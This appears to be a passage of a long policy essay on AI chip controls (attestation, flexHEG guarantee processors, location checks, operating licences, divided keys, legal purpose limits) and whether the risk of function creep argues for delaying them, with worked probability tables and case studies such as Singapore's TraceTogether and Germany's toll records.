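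Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, proposed a remedy called owner override, which would have let owners make their computers send any attestation they chose. Companies could then not have used attestation to require their own software. Attestation would still have protected owners against hackers, who could not use the override. Owner override would not work for export controls, because a smuggler who owned the chips could use it to send a false report.

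### Laws against breaking digital locks

Copyright law can make it illegal to break a technical lock. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law of 1998, forbids people to bypass a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and separately forbids them to distribute tools for doing so. Firmware is a copyrighted work, so an owner who breaks a lock to repair a machine may violate the law without copying anything for sale. Spider's Web reports that John Deere, the tractor manufacturer, used the DMCA for years to threaten independent repair shops.

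American courts have limited such claims. In 2004 one federal appeals court ruled against the printer maker Lexmark in a dispute over chips for compatible cartridges, and another rejected a claim over garage-door remotes. The Librarian of Congress also grants exemptions every three years. But the repair exemptions mostly cover consumer devices, vehicles and medical equipment, and none clearly covers a data-centre GPU. They let owners bypass a lock but don't permit the sale of tools for doing so, which may leave owners who lack the skill with little benefit.

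European law gives owners somewhat more freedom. Woźniak cites a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that the lawful buyer of a program may decompile it (translate it back into a form people can read) to correct errors, even if the correction consists of disabling a function. Newag argues that this does not protect Dragon Sector, because the researchers unlocked the trains by changing stored settings and did not correct any error in the software. If the Polish courts accept that argument, a company could have the right to repair a program but no right to study it when the fault turns out to be a setting.

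### Why a mandate might add little

AI chip makers can already restrict their customers without a governance law. Nvidia signs its firmware, and Rohlf suggests that its confidential-computing features, which protect data while a GPU is processing it, could in theory support chip governance. Nvidia's software for sharing a GPU among several virtual computers already obtains licences from a server and slows down without one. Contracts can also restrict customers. Since late 2017 the licence for Nvidia's gaming drivers has forbidden most uses in data centres, which steers data-centre customers towards more expensive cards. Many customers are also reluctant to leave because they have written their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform.

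Attestation protects customers as well as restricting them. Before uploading a valuable model, a company that rents GPUs from a neocloud can check that they are genuine and that nobody has altered their firmware. Banning attestation to prevent lock-in would take away that protection.

Large buyers can also resist lock-in. The cloud companies that saw little point in Intel On Demand order processors in huge numbers and can buy from AMD or design their own. They also buy most of the best AI chips, and Google and Amazon already make chips that compete with Nvidia's. A small neocloud has less bargaining power and may depend on Nvidia for its place in the queue for chips.

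Competition law offers some protection to buyers who cannot resist on their own, but it can be slow. Poland's competition authority opened an inquiry into Newag after the allegations became public in December 2023, and more than two years later Spider's Web reported no finding. A delay that long matters more for an AI chip that is competitive for perhaps five years than for a train that may run for several decades.

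### What a mandate would change

A mandate would give chip makers a better excuse for their locks. If a customer complained today that Nvidia had blocked an independent repair, the company would have to justify the block on technical or commercial grounds. Under a mandate, it could say that the government required a chain of signed firmware and that any exception might help smugglers. That might be true for the location check but false for a paid feature that used the same chain. A regulator would need access to the firmware to check.

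A mandate would probably also bring a ban on removal, since a control that owners may lawfully remove would not stop smuggling. Suppose one piece of firmware enforces both an export licence and a charge for a faster connection between chips. An owner who bypassed the charge could also disturb the export control, and might then face prosecution under export law, which carries up to 20 years in prison. The DMCA's maximum sentence for a first offence is five years, and its criminal penalties apply only to deliberate violations for commercial or financial gain. Few repair companies would take the risk of prosecution under export law, even if none were ever prosecuted.

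Requiring a licensing module in every AI chip might also weaken the kind of resistance that defeated Intel On Demand, because customers could no longer avoid the module by changing suppliers. Rivals could still compete by promising not to charge for features or transfers, but buyers would have to trust that promise for the life of the chip.

The controls would cost small chip makers more per chip than large ones. Suppose that designing the security module, getting it certified and running the licence servers costs $60 million, however many chips are sold. A company that sells three million chips would pay $20 for each, while a start-up that sells 20,000 would pay $3,000. On a $30,000 chip, that is less than 0.1% of the price for the large company and 10% for the start-up. The real figures could be lower, especially if a government paid for a design that anyone could use. But if the cost keeps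 new companies out of the market, customers will have fewer alternatives when an established maker adds a commercial lock.

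## Which safeguards could hold the controls to their purpose?

No single safeguard would prevent all five kinds of expansion. Leaving the off-switch out of a chip ensures that nobody can use one, but officials can still find new uses for the chip's location reports. Dividing the keys among several governments makes a new command harder to issue, but it does not restrict data that an agency already holds. A law can restrict that data, but legislators can repeal it.

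Safeguards also differ in whether they stop a keyholder that changes its mind about what a control is for, a government that compels an unwilling keyholder, or an outsider who steals the keys.

| Safeguard | Whom it could stop | What it could prevent | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving a power out of the hardware | Keyholder, government and outsider | New powers | New purposes, targets and users for the remaining powers |
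| Open, auditable firmware | A keyholder or government acting in secret | Hidden new powers | New uses of data on a server |
| Yes-or-no reports | Anyone who wants the data | New purposes and users for the data | New targets and new powers |
| Divided keys | One keyholder, its government, or a thief with one key | Any expansion that needs a new signed command | New uses of data already collected |
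| Purpose limitation in law | Keyholder and officials | New purposes and users | Outsiders, and later changes to the law |
| Expiry date in law | Keyholder and officials | Any kind, if the law lapses | Anything before the date |
| Court approval | Officials | New purposes and targets | Uses that officials never bring to court |
| Published use | Nobody directly | Unnoticed expansion of any kind | Open expansion |

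None of the technical safeguards deals with compulsion. Nvidia made its tracking software compulsory for foreign neoclouds without changing what the software does.

### Leaving powers out

Owners do not have to rely on anyone's promise not to shut down their chips if the chips can prove their location but have no remote shutdown mechanism. A keyholder could not shut them down, even under government order, and a thief who stole the keys would gain only location data.

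A later update may add a power that the first version left out. Hodgkins and colleagues point out that Secure Boot, the common check on a device's firmware signature at start-up, is already an extreme way of throttling a chip, and they describe operating licences as closely related to it. A chip with Secure Boot and updatable firmware therefore has some of what a licence needs. To leave the power out for good, a maker would have to omit hardware that a secure licence depends on, such as a tamper-resistant usage counter, or make the firmware unchangeable and give up the ability to repair security flaws.

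To prevent governments from misusing chip controls, Hodgkins and colleagues reject unrestricted official access to AI models and chip records. They want firm limits on what data leaves a chip, who may see it and what they may do with it. They also suggest research into licences that several parties issue together. They note that even a monitoring agency that followed its rules would attract attackers who wanted its data or its power to disrupt AI work. They are unsure how much chip controls would add to the surveillance tools that authoritarian governments already have.

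One proposed safeguard is to monitor only the riskiest hardware, leaving out ordinary processors and gaming GPUs. This would exempt almost everyone, since high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. It would also limit the extension of controls to new targets, but somebody must keep deciding which chips are risky, and BIS has already widened its own definition once.

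The same paper suggests that chip makers could also use the mechanisms to enforce their terms of service, for example against customers who connect gaming GPUs to train AI models. The paper would exempt gaming GPUs from monitoring to protect privacy, but it also suggests that their makers might profit from monitoring them. A rule against new purposes would therefore have to bind the makers as well as the government.

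### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A more ambitious approach is to build the limits into the chip's security system. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design called flexHEG. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a guarantee processor, a small second processor that can read everything going into and out of the chip. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and might also destroy the AI chip. The tamper response would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

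In a verification-only system, the guarantee processor would help the owner prove claims about the chip's work but would not block anything. In a ruleset system, it would also enforce rules, for example by refusing to continue a very large training run unless the model had passed certain tests.

The system's reports could be very narrow. To prove that a training run stayed below a limit, each device would sign a receipt for the computing it had contributed. The guarantee processors would add up the receipts and report only that the total was below the limit. To verify location, a chip could measure its distance from a server without identifying itself, and report only that it was in an allowed area. A trade negotiator would learn much less from these reports than from a register of every chip's location and user.

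A yes-or-no answer protects the owner only if the question stays the same. Each answer to a freely chosen question can halve a list of possible sites, so ten answers are enough to pick out one data centre among 1,024. The owner therefore needs some control over the questions. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the flexHEG series, describes a system in which users would always know what they were verifying and could refuse. But a government can punish a refusal, and Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that governments might compel owners to report even if the device did not.

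Petrie and colleagues also want the whole design to be open source. Owners would still need to know that the chip runs the published code and that the silicon matches the published design, so the researchers propose that experts from rival countries review the design together and take sample components apart. That would go well beyond Nvidia's publication of its tracking agent's code, but owners still would not know what an agency did with a report after receiving it.

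### Rules for everyone and power over one owner

Petrie and colleagues distinguish rules from what they call discretionary enforcement. A rule would normally apply to every chip, so its writers could not easily single out one owner. A discretionary mechanism lets an authority make decisions about a particular device or user.

Operating licences are discretionary because the issuer can renew one data centre's licences and refuse another's. The paper treats expiring licences as the only reliable off-switch. An owner could block a "stop" signal from reaching the chip, but cannot forge a renewal that the issuer withholds.

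Location limits also involve discretion, though less obviously. Under this design, a chip would restrict itself unless it got a prompt reply from a trusted server. Whoever runs the servers decides which places are allowed, even if the rule seems to treat everyone alike. If the chips identify themselves, the operator can also shut down a particular one by not answering it.

One paper suggests hiding each chip's identity from the servers and letting chips accept replies from servers in several countries. The paper acknowledges that the first remedy is weak because the servers' operator could ignore any chip that did not identify itself. The second seems stronger, because one country could no longer disable a chip by staying silent. Neither problem arises if the chip only reports its location and keeps working whatever reply it gets.

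General rules can also target one country in practice. *International Security Applications* gives the example of a rule that slows a type of chip or AI model used mainly in one country. A coalition might adopt it over a political disagreement, or to force a leading AI developer to share its technology.

### Who must agree to new rules

The basic flexHEG arrangement would have a small group of approvers, probably major states or groups of states. The maker would put the approvers' public keys into each device during assembly. Updates would then work as follows:

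1. Every approver must sign a firmware update that changes the rules.
2. Each update expires after a set time, for example three months, and a chip without a current update locks down.
3. If the approvers cannot agree on a new update, a smaller number of them, such as a majority, can extend the old one.

The first step gives every approver a veto over new rules. Expiry forces owners to install new rules instead of keeping old ones. But together, these would let one approver stop every chip by refusing to sign anything. A state that had secretly bypassed the system on its own chips could then disable everyone else's. The third step therefore allows extensions without unanimous agreement.

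Extensions also create problems. If one signature were enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. If extensions needed a majority of only three approvers, any two could threaten to shut down the third's chips.

*International Security Applications* does not treat all such pressure as abuse. It suggests that the power to block extensions could help some states obtain a fairer share of AI's benefits or higher safety standards. In a related proposal, each bloc could disable much of the others' computing, which would help states that were behind negotiate a slowdown or access to technology. Because these uses are proposed openly, they would not be function creep. But the same designs would also let states bargain over tariffs, unless something else prevented it.

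According to the series' second part, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), an update could also change the approval rules themselves, such as who approves later updates or how many signatures they need. Minor changes, such as moving a limit within a fixed range, could need fewer signatures than changes to the whole system. That would save time, but it would also make a series of small changes easier to approve than a single large one.

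### Limits that no update can remove

A baseline ruleset would guarantee some computing whatever the approvers did. A chip whose licence or rules expired would fall back to the baseline instead of stopping. Small groups of chips might remain free to run anything, and larger groups might run models that authorities had permanently approved as safe. This would make it harder for a supplier to shut down a foreign country's hospitals or banks, if their systems fell within the baseline.

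The baseline is difficult to set because a generous one would leave little for the system to control, and a strict one would give owners little protection. Nobody could reliably repair a security flaw in the baseline, because nobody could force a change to it.

Another option is a ratchet that lets the rules be loosened but not tightened. In the simplest version, owners can decline updates, so they would accept only those that gave them more freedom. This would prevent authorities from adding an off-switch later, but it would also prevent them from adding a limit when a new danger appeared. Being able to add such limits is the main reason to build flexible controls before anyone knows what they will be needed for.

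The original flexHEG idea included a stronger protection, in which the first rules would restrict all later ones. For example, an update could not require a chip to report to the authorities. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo, said that checking rules on the chip would remove the need for central chip registries, location tracking and human inspections.

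A year later, Petrie and colleagues judged that restricting future updates was probably not feasible in early versions, because engineers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" precisely and write a bottom layer of firmware that was correct from the start. They also concluded that early devices would need occasional inspections, and that inspectors would need a register of owners and locations. The change was candid and well reasoned, but it shows the risk of supporting a control because of a safeguard that engineers have yet to build.

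Petrie and colleagues concluded that the closest realistic substitute was probably a verification-only system without forced updates. Such a system gives up direct enforcement, so a country that broke an agreement would face only the reactions of other countries. Chips might also let owners bind themselves to a rule for a fixed period, in a way others could check.

FlexHEG remains a design. The 2024 memo expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025, but Ansari, reviewing work published up to April 2026, still placed it in a category without working prototypes. Ansari also warns that the guarantee processor would be a single point of failure. *Technical Options* estimates that a development programme would cost $10 million to $100 million, and that deployment could follow in two to four years if the parts were easy to integrate. It also says government-backed attackers can probably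 defeat today's best enclosures.

The likely order of events also matters, because American companies and the US government would presumably hold most of the keys until international approval came. Petrie and colleagues imagine that commercial security needs and American export controls will lead to funding for the first versions, and that governments will then require them in certain data centres. International approval would come later, perhaps after a serious AI incident.

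### How much does dividing the keys help?

Suppose a command that stops chips needs signatures from three of five keyholders, and each keyholder independently has a 0.3 probability of giving in to improper pressure. The chance that exactly three give in is about 0.132, that exactly four do is 0.028, and that all five do is 0.002. The total chance of abuse is about 0.16, compared with 0.3 for a single keyholder.

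The control must also work when people need it. If each keyholder has a 0.8 probability of agreeing to act in a real crisis, the probability that at least three will agree is 0.94.

| Signatures needed | Chance of abuse | Chance the control works in a real crisis |
|---|---|---|
| The only keyholder's | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.83 | Over 0.99 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
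| 5 of 5 | 0.002 | 0.33 |

On these invented figures, a three-of-five rule is better than a single keyholder both at preventing abuse and at working in a real crisis. Requiring all five signatures almost eliminates abuse, but the control then fails in two out of three real crises. A four-of-five rule might suit an off-switch, where abuse does great harm, while three of five might suit a milder control.

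The advantage disappears if the keyholders are likely to give in. If each had a 0.6 probability of giving in, the chance of abuse under a three-of-five rule would be 0.68, slightly higher than the 0.6 with one keyholder.

The advantage over a single keyholder also disappears if the keyholders answer to the same government. Suppose three of the five are American companies, and a single order from Washington would make all three sign or all three refuse. If Washington gives an improper order to sign with probability 0.3, the command gets its three signatures with probability 0.3, and the other two keyholders cannot prevent it. In a real crisis, the three companies all sign with probability 0.8, which is also no better than a single keyholder.

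Putting even two keyholders under one government weakens the arrangement. If those two always act together and the other three decide independently, the chance of abuse rises from 0.16 to about 0.22. The number of separate governments therefore matters more than the number of companies or offices. But separate governments may not act independently if they share an interest or depend on the same ally, as Europe did when American sanctions pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks in 2018.

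Operating licences reverse the calculation, because chips stop when keyholders do not sign. If renewal needed all five signatures, any one keyholder could stop the chips by refusing, and the chance of abuse would be 0.83. If one signature were enough, all five would have to refuse, and the chance would fall to 0.002. A strict-sounding rule such as unanimous approval can therefore protect owners from new commands but leave them badly exposed to a refused licence.

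*International Security Applications* suggests letting any one of several major states renew a licence, so that an owner's chips would be disabled only if every state refused. This would strongly protect owners against trade coercion, since each would need only one friendly government. But it would also make a crisis shut-off unreliable. On the same figures, the probability that all five states would refuse to renew is 0.33, and a state sheltering a dangerous project could keep the project's chips running.

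### Promises and purpose limitation

Divided keys do not protect data that has already reached a government server. Protection for that data should come mainly from the law, and an official assurance is a poor substitute.

From at least mid-2020, several Singaporean ministers gave blanket assurances that they would use data from TraceTogether, the country's COVID-19 contact-tracing system, only to trace contacts, according to a parliamentary speech published by the opposition Workers' Party (2021). Mothership (2021), a Singaporean news site, reported that 78% of people were taking part by January 2021.

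On 4 January 2021 a member of parliament asked whether the police could use TraceTogether data. Tan (2021), in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, answered that the Criminal Procedure Code already let them obtain "any data" for criminal investigations, including TraceTogether's. Asia Law Network's *Why is everyone suddenly buzzing about TraceTogether?* quotes the provision, which lets an officer demand a copy of computer data by written order if the officer considers the data "necessary or desirable" for an investigation. The system's privacy statement also changed on 4 January.

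Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, told parliament that he had forgotten about the Criminal Procedure Code when he gave his assurance. If so, nobody had to plan the second use, because a general law already permitted it. The government had published the software's source code to reassure people about privacy. Experts could use it to check how the software worked, but not to find out which other laws applied to the data.

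TraceTogether's data thus had a purpose and a group of users that the public had not accepted. In a statement on its digital ministry's website on 8 January, MDDI's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), the government admitted its error and promised a law to limit police use to serious offences. The police would be able to use the data for seven categories of crime, according to MustShareNews' *SNDGO Acknowledges Error In Not Stating That Police Can Access Data*. Parliament passed the law that February. It narrowed police access but also authorised that access for as long as the data existed.

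Australia had set a stricter limit from the start. In April 2020, Prime Minister Scott Morrison said it was a crime for any public official outside the health services to access contact-tracing data, according to another Mothership (2021) report.

Germany's motorway toll for lorries, which started in 2005, had already raised the same problem. It uses satellite positioning and roadside cameras, so its records can show where a lorry has been. The toll law allows officials to use the data only for the toll, and adds that nobody may transfer, use or seize it under any other law. The second rule matters because the Singaporean police obtained TraceTogether data through another law.

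Late in 2005, after a lorry driver killed a car-park attendant, Germany's interior minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, called for the police to have access to toll records despite the ban. Parliament kept the ban and carried it into a new toll law in 2011. The ban was still in the law in the early 2020s, but Germany has since amended that law, including for a carbon charge that began in December 2023, so anyone copying the ban today would need to check its current wording.

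The German toll example shows that a purpose limit can survive strong pressure, but the conditions were favourable. Toll collection is a narrow purpose, and German haulage companies and drivers can vote, lobby and sue. "National security" is a much broader purpose, and most of the owners affected by American chip controls would be foreign.

*International Security Applications* proposes that governments commit to using flexHEG "explicitly and exclusively" against genuine threats to international security. That would rule out little, since a government could describe the supply of rare earths as a security matter. A better limit would name the permitted act, such as detecting illegally moved chips, and forbid any other use under any other law. It would also cover copies of the records held by the chip maker as well as those held by the government. Huizenga's June version of the Chip Security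 Act contains no such limit on the location records it would authorise.

### Expiry dates, courts and published records

An expiry date forces legislators to decide again whether to keep a power. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set an end date of 31 December 2005 for 16 surveillance provisions. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent, and it kept renewing the other two until they lapsed in March 2020. The expiry dates gave opponents several chances to object, but they usually lost.

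If a law on chip controls has an expiry date, the government loses its power over the chips unless legislators renew the law. An expiring licence has the opposite default, because the owner loses the use of the chips unless a keyholder renews it. The law could require firmware that removes the licence check on a fixed date unless legislators vote to keep it. Without such firmware, the legal authority might end while the off-switch remained in every chip, where a later government could use it.

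Courts can restrain officials in individual cases, as they do with wiretaps. A similar rule could require an agency to get a judge's approval before shutting down a particular owner's chips or giving their location records to another agency. In an emergency, the agency might act first and seek approval within a few days.

Secret court approval protects people much less. From 2006, a secret American court let the government collect phone records in bulk under one of the two renewed PATRIOT Act provisions, with no lawyer arguing for the people affected. The public learned of it from a leak in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never allowed it. A chip-control court would need opposing lawyers, published rulings and a clear right for foreign owners to bring cases.

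Regular public reports would help outsiders notice an expansion of the controls before it became established. An agency could report how many chips it checked, how many licences it refused, which other agencies received data, and for what purpose. Companies could publish the requests they received, though secrecy orders might prevent that.

Cryptography can confirm only some of these figures. A signed licence or update is evidence that the keyholder issued it. *Technical Options* notes that proving a keyholder did not sign something is much harder and would probably take secure records from every device that holds a copy of the private key. Data use leaves even less evidence, because an official can read a location report without signing anything. An outside inspector would need access to the agency's own logs to detect this.

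## Does the risk of function creep mean the controls should wait?

The case for waiting rests on five claims:

1. Chip makers will build the controls if governments back them now.
2. Redirecting the controls to a new use will cost little.
3. Somebody with the power to redirect them will want to.
4. Safeguards will fail to prevent it.
5. The harm will exceed the benefit of having the controls ready for a crisis.

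The first four claims together predict function creep. Function creep alone is no reason to wait, because a control that governments misuse in ordinary years could still be worth having if it prevented a catastrophe. So critics also need the last claim, which is the hardest to support.

### Which controls are coming

It is too late to delay location checks. Nvidia already requires them of foreign neoclouds, and the Chip Security Act, which Eastland expects to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, is close to becoming law. The Act would cost the government little. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. The estimate leaves out most of what exporters would spend, because federal budget rules do not treat the conditions of an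 export licence as a mandate on business.

The claim is much weaker for hardened operating licences and off-switches, which are the controls most open to abuse but are still only designs. Huizenga's June 2026 text does not direct the Commerce Department to require off-switches, and it exempts chips inside the United States. CNAS argued in 2024 that on-chip governance needs no secret monitoring or back doors, because an owner could make a claim about a chip's work and use the chip to prove it.

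The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, relies on the same difference in *The Chip Security Act*. It says a signal-delay check would place a chip within about 50 miles but could not slow it down or reveal what it was computing. The fund also says the bill forbids kill switches, which overstates what the bill does. It says location data would stay with companies unless they found evidence of diversion or tampering, but under Huizenga's text the department could keep its own record of where every exported chip is and who uses it.

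### What a cheap change can and cannot do

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence shows how little effort it can take to change what a tool is used for. When the software came out, Jacobs wrote in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it was unlikely to work against smuggling because data centres could decline to install it. In November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Nvidia began requiring South-East Asian cloud companies to enrol if they wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips. The wider requirement for neoclouds followed on 30 November.

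Nvidia could extend the tracking to new customers just by changing its terms, but it would have to build a separate mechanism to stop their chips from working. An operating licence that had to be renewed would already provide that mechanism, so refusing a renewal over a tariff dispute would take no more engineering than refusing one over smuggling.

### Who would want to redirect them

The White House has shown that it wants room to bargain with chip exports. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would let Congress block export licences for advanced chips. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill and endorsed a post that said the bill would handicap Trump's ability to position the United States against China, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

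The Pentagon also tried to blacklist Anthropic, an American company, under a procurement law historically reserved for foreign adversaries such as Huawei, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects security officials' worries to spread from AI models that anyone can download to models that paying customers use and to poorly guarded data centres.

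None of these officials needed a chip-level control, though. The Pentagon used a procurement law, and the government sought its 25% share of H200 sales through a licence and a tariff. Officials with tools like these may never bother to adapt a location check. However, a sales ban doesn't stop chips that a buyer already owns. Officials are therefore likely to be most tempted to redirect chip-level licences and off-switches, which could stop those chips.

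### How often safeguards fail

Safeguards do not always fail. Germany kept the police out of its road-toll records, and the encryption limit in the American wiretapping law has lasted more than thirty years. In the Anthropic case, a federal judge found that the blacklisting was probably unlawful retaliation under the First Amendment, though a data centre in Malaysia could not count on the same protection.

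The Chip Security Act became narrower in one respect before it reached a final vote. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025) would have made the Commerce Department look for improvements to the tracking that served "any national security or foreign policy objective" the Secretary considered appropriate, and then require any it identified. By June 2026 Huizenga had dropped that open-ended aim and changed "shall" to "may". But the new list of aims includes ensuring American "technology leadership", which could justify changes that have little to do with smuggling.

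Nobody has measured how often such limits hold, so the fourth claim is better stated as a probability. Whether that probability is too high depends on what the controls would achieve.

### Critics who expect more harm than good

In *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* (2024), Vipra argues that policymakers should reject the controls outright. She says they would push other countries to develop their own chips and so would probably fail at their original purpose. Function creep would remain, because the controls would still make it easier for governments to watch people and companies, and for companies to control hardware after selling it. She thinks resistance has to come before the controls exist, because volunteers who can write open-source software cannot afford to make a rival AI chip.

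This argument is weaker because buyers who switch to another country's chips also escape the function creep. But the buyers who switch may be the ones the controls were meant to restrain. If China stopped using American chips and Malaysia kept using them, the controls would do nothing about a dangerous project in China but would still give Washington power over data centres in Malaysia.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, objects mainly on security grounds to chips that inspect the computations running on them for malicious uses of AI. Such chips could help developers of open models, who cannot monitor how people use their models. But Ball calls the inspection a "government-mandated security vulnerability" at the very least, and at worst a back door for surveillance of all AI computing on those chips. His precedent is the Chinese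 hacking of American phone networks, which were required to allow wiretapping, although much of the damage might have happened without that requirement.

Ball was criticising inspection of a chip's work, and his security objection applies less clearly to a check that reveals only the chip's location. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy does extend the objection to location checks, which it says would create new vulnerabilities. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the checks would use attestation channels the chips already have. Ball was a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that backs the bill. In *The Chip Security Act*, the foundation argues that the United States can export chips more freely if it knows they have reached the right buyers. Neither Ball nor Vipra appears to have publicly revised their own positions.

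Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) take a middle position in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They list remote enforcement through hardware as an option, though the 19 authors disagree about which options, if any, are desirable. They would limit controls on computing to risks that justify acting before any harm occurs, which in practice would reserve remote enforcement for cases of extreme expected harm. They also want governments to periodically review which technologies they control.

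### The main reply to the critics

The fullest recent defence of AI chip controls is the blogger Scott Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, published on Astral Codex Ten in July 2026. He defends Plan A, AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. Under the plan, chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with their governments and accept inspections, and either country would eventually be able to halt the chips.

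Alexander compares this with the American rules for controlled drugs such as Xanax, and guesses that it would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance, with little effect on anybody's freedom. The comparison is less reassuring than he intends. Pharmacies must enter each sale in a state database for doctors, as he mentions, but state laws later opened such databases to the police. Chip controls might also let a regulator switch off a chip after it is sold, which a drug regulator cannot do with a pill.

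He concedes that a less idealistic government could adopt only the parts of Plan A that concentrate power. His best argument is that many of the harms are coming anyway. Rules that the Trump administration adopted in January 2026 already require identity checks on chip buyers and independent laboratory tests of the chips. If governments will build such powers for trade reasons regardless, refusing to prepare for a crisis prevents less harm than critics suppose.

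Alexander wants governments to take "low-risk, reversible steps" for now. He is not asking for off-switches, and he expects strong measures only once the danger is clearer. His dispute with a moderate critic is therefore mostly about which steps are reversible.

### An early-or-late calculation

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these arguments fit together. Suppose the probability of a severe AI crisis while the controls are in service is 0.05. If the controls are ready when the crisis happens, they avert a loss of 1,000 units. Building them costs 10 units, and function creep, if it happens, does 200 units of harm.

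If governments wait, they build controls only when the crisis comes. These late controls are one-fifth as effective, so they avert a loss of 200, and the probability of function creep is 0.8. This calculation leaves out their cost.

If p is the probability of creep when governments build early, building early is worth 0.05 × 1,000 − 10 − 200p, or 40 − 200p. Waiting is worth 0.05 × (200 − 0.8 × 200), or 2. Building early is worth more if p is below 0.19.

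Suppose distrust of the controls drives foreign buyers to other suppliers, so that the controls no longer cover 30% of the chips. Early controls then avert a loss of only 700, and building them early is the better choice only if p is below 0.115.

| Change to the invented numbers | Early building wins if its creep probability is below |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.19 |
| Distrust removes 30% of coverage | 0.115 |
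| Distrust removes 30% of coverage, and creep does 30% less harm | 0.16 |
| Building costs nothing | 0.24 |
| The crisis has a probability of 0.02 | 0.05 |
| The crisis has a probability of 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Creep does half as much harm | 0.34 |

Whether to build the controls early depends most on the probability of a crisis. Two people who agree on everything about function creep could still disagree about building early if one puts that probability at 2% and the other at 10%.

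The cost of building the controls matters much less. For location checks, $12 million of work at BIS is tiny compared with the losses in a severe crisis. The benefits to ordinary enforcement might also justify the cost, since the Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024.

Controls could either reduce or increase coverage. A large market can disappear quickly, whatever the reason. In autumn 2025, according to the AI Now Institute, China's internet regulator barred companies from buying Nvidia's H20. But supporters think verification would increase coverage by making Washington willing to allow sales to more countries. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that it lets you "have your cake and eat it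 too". That is plausible for a location check, which places little burden on an honest buyer, but less plausible for an off-switch.

Vipra's prediction directly challenges the assumed benefit of early controls, which is averting a loss of 1,000. Even with no risk of creep, and with the other numbers unchanged, building early is better than waiting only if the controls have more than a 0.24 chance of working in the crisis.

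Alexander's argument shifts the comparison toward building early. Suppose governments that wait still face a 0.1 probability of the same harm of 200, because they build tracking for trade enforcement anyway. Waiting is then worth −18 instead of 2, and building early is better if p is below 0.29.

p depends on how easy the controls are to redirect, whether somebody wants to redirect them, and whether the safeguards fail. If the probabilities are 0.8 that redirection is easy, 0.8 that somebody wants it and 0.3 that the safeguards fail, then p is about 0.19, right at the limit. This calculation treats the three as independent, which favours building early. A government that badly wants a new use will also work harder to get round the safeguards, so the true figure would probably be higher.

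### Rules written in calm and in panic

Supporters of early building also argue that governments write better rules in calm than in panic. Governments' tendency to keep some of the powers they take in a crisis (the emergency ratchet) supports this argument, but it has little effect on the calculation. If late controls carried no risk of creep, waiting would be worth 10 instead of 2, and the limit for early building would fall only from 0.19 to 0.15. The change is small because governments write late rules only if the crisis happens, which is one time in twenty, while early controls can creep either way.

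The argument for building early is stronger if rules made in a panic are much worse, as well as more likely to creep. If creep in late controls did 1,000 of harm instead of 200, building early would be the better choice at any creep probability below 0.35. Emergency powers over all large-scale computing, adopted in a week and never repealed, might do that much damage.

A frightened government can rewrite the rules even if the controls were built early. If a crisis raised the probability of function creep to 0.8 for early controls as well, that probability would have to be below about 0.16 without a crisis for building early to be the better choice.

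Scandals have shaped today's rules too. The Chip Security Act gained urgency in March 2026 after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a server maker, with diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how the scandal over Huang then strengthened the push for stricter controls in the defence bill. The scandals were about smuggling and espionage, so they pushed Congress towards trade enforcement rather than limits on later uses of the controls.

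### Courses between building and waiting

Governments could pay for research without installing anything. If this costs 2 and makes late controls half as good as early ones, instead of one-fifth as good, then on the invented numbers research is worth 0.05 × (500 − 0.8 × 200) − 2, or 15. That is far more than waiting without it. Building early is then better only if p is below 0.125.

Half as good may be optimistic, however. Even if research produces a finished design, new chips would still need about four years to replace enough of the old ones. The design would help in a crisis that builds slowly, but hardly at all in one that ends within months.

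American policy already includes some research, but mainly as a step towards deployment. In its AI plan, the White House tells officials to explore location verification, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Huizenga's June text would give the Commerce Department 210 days to report on possible mechanisms and a year to require one, so officials would have little time to act on an unfavourable finding.

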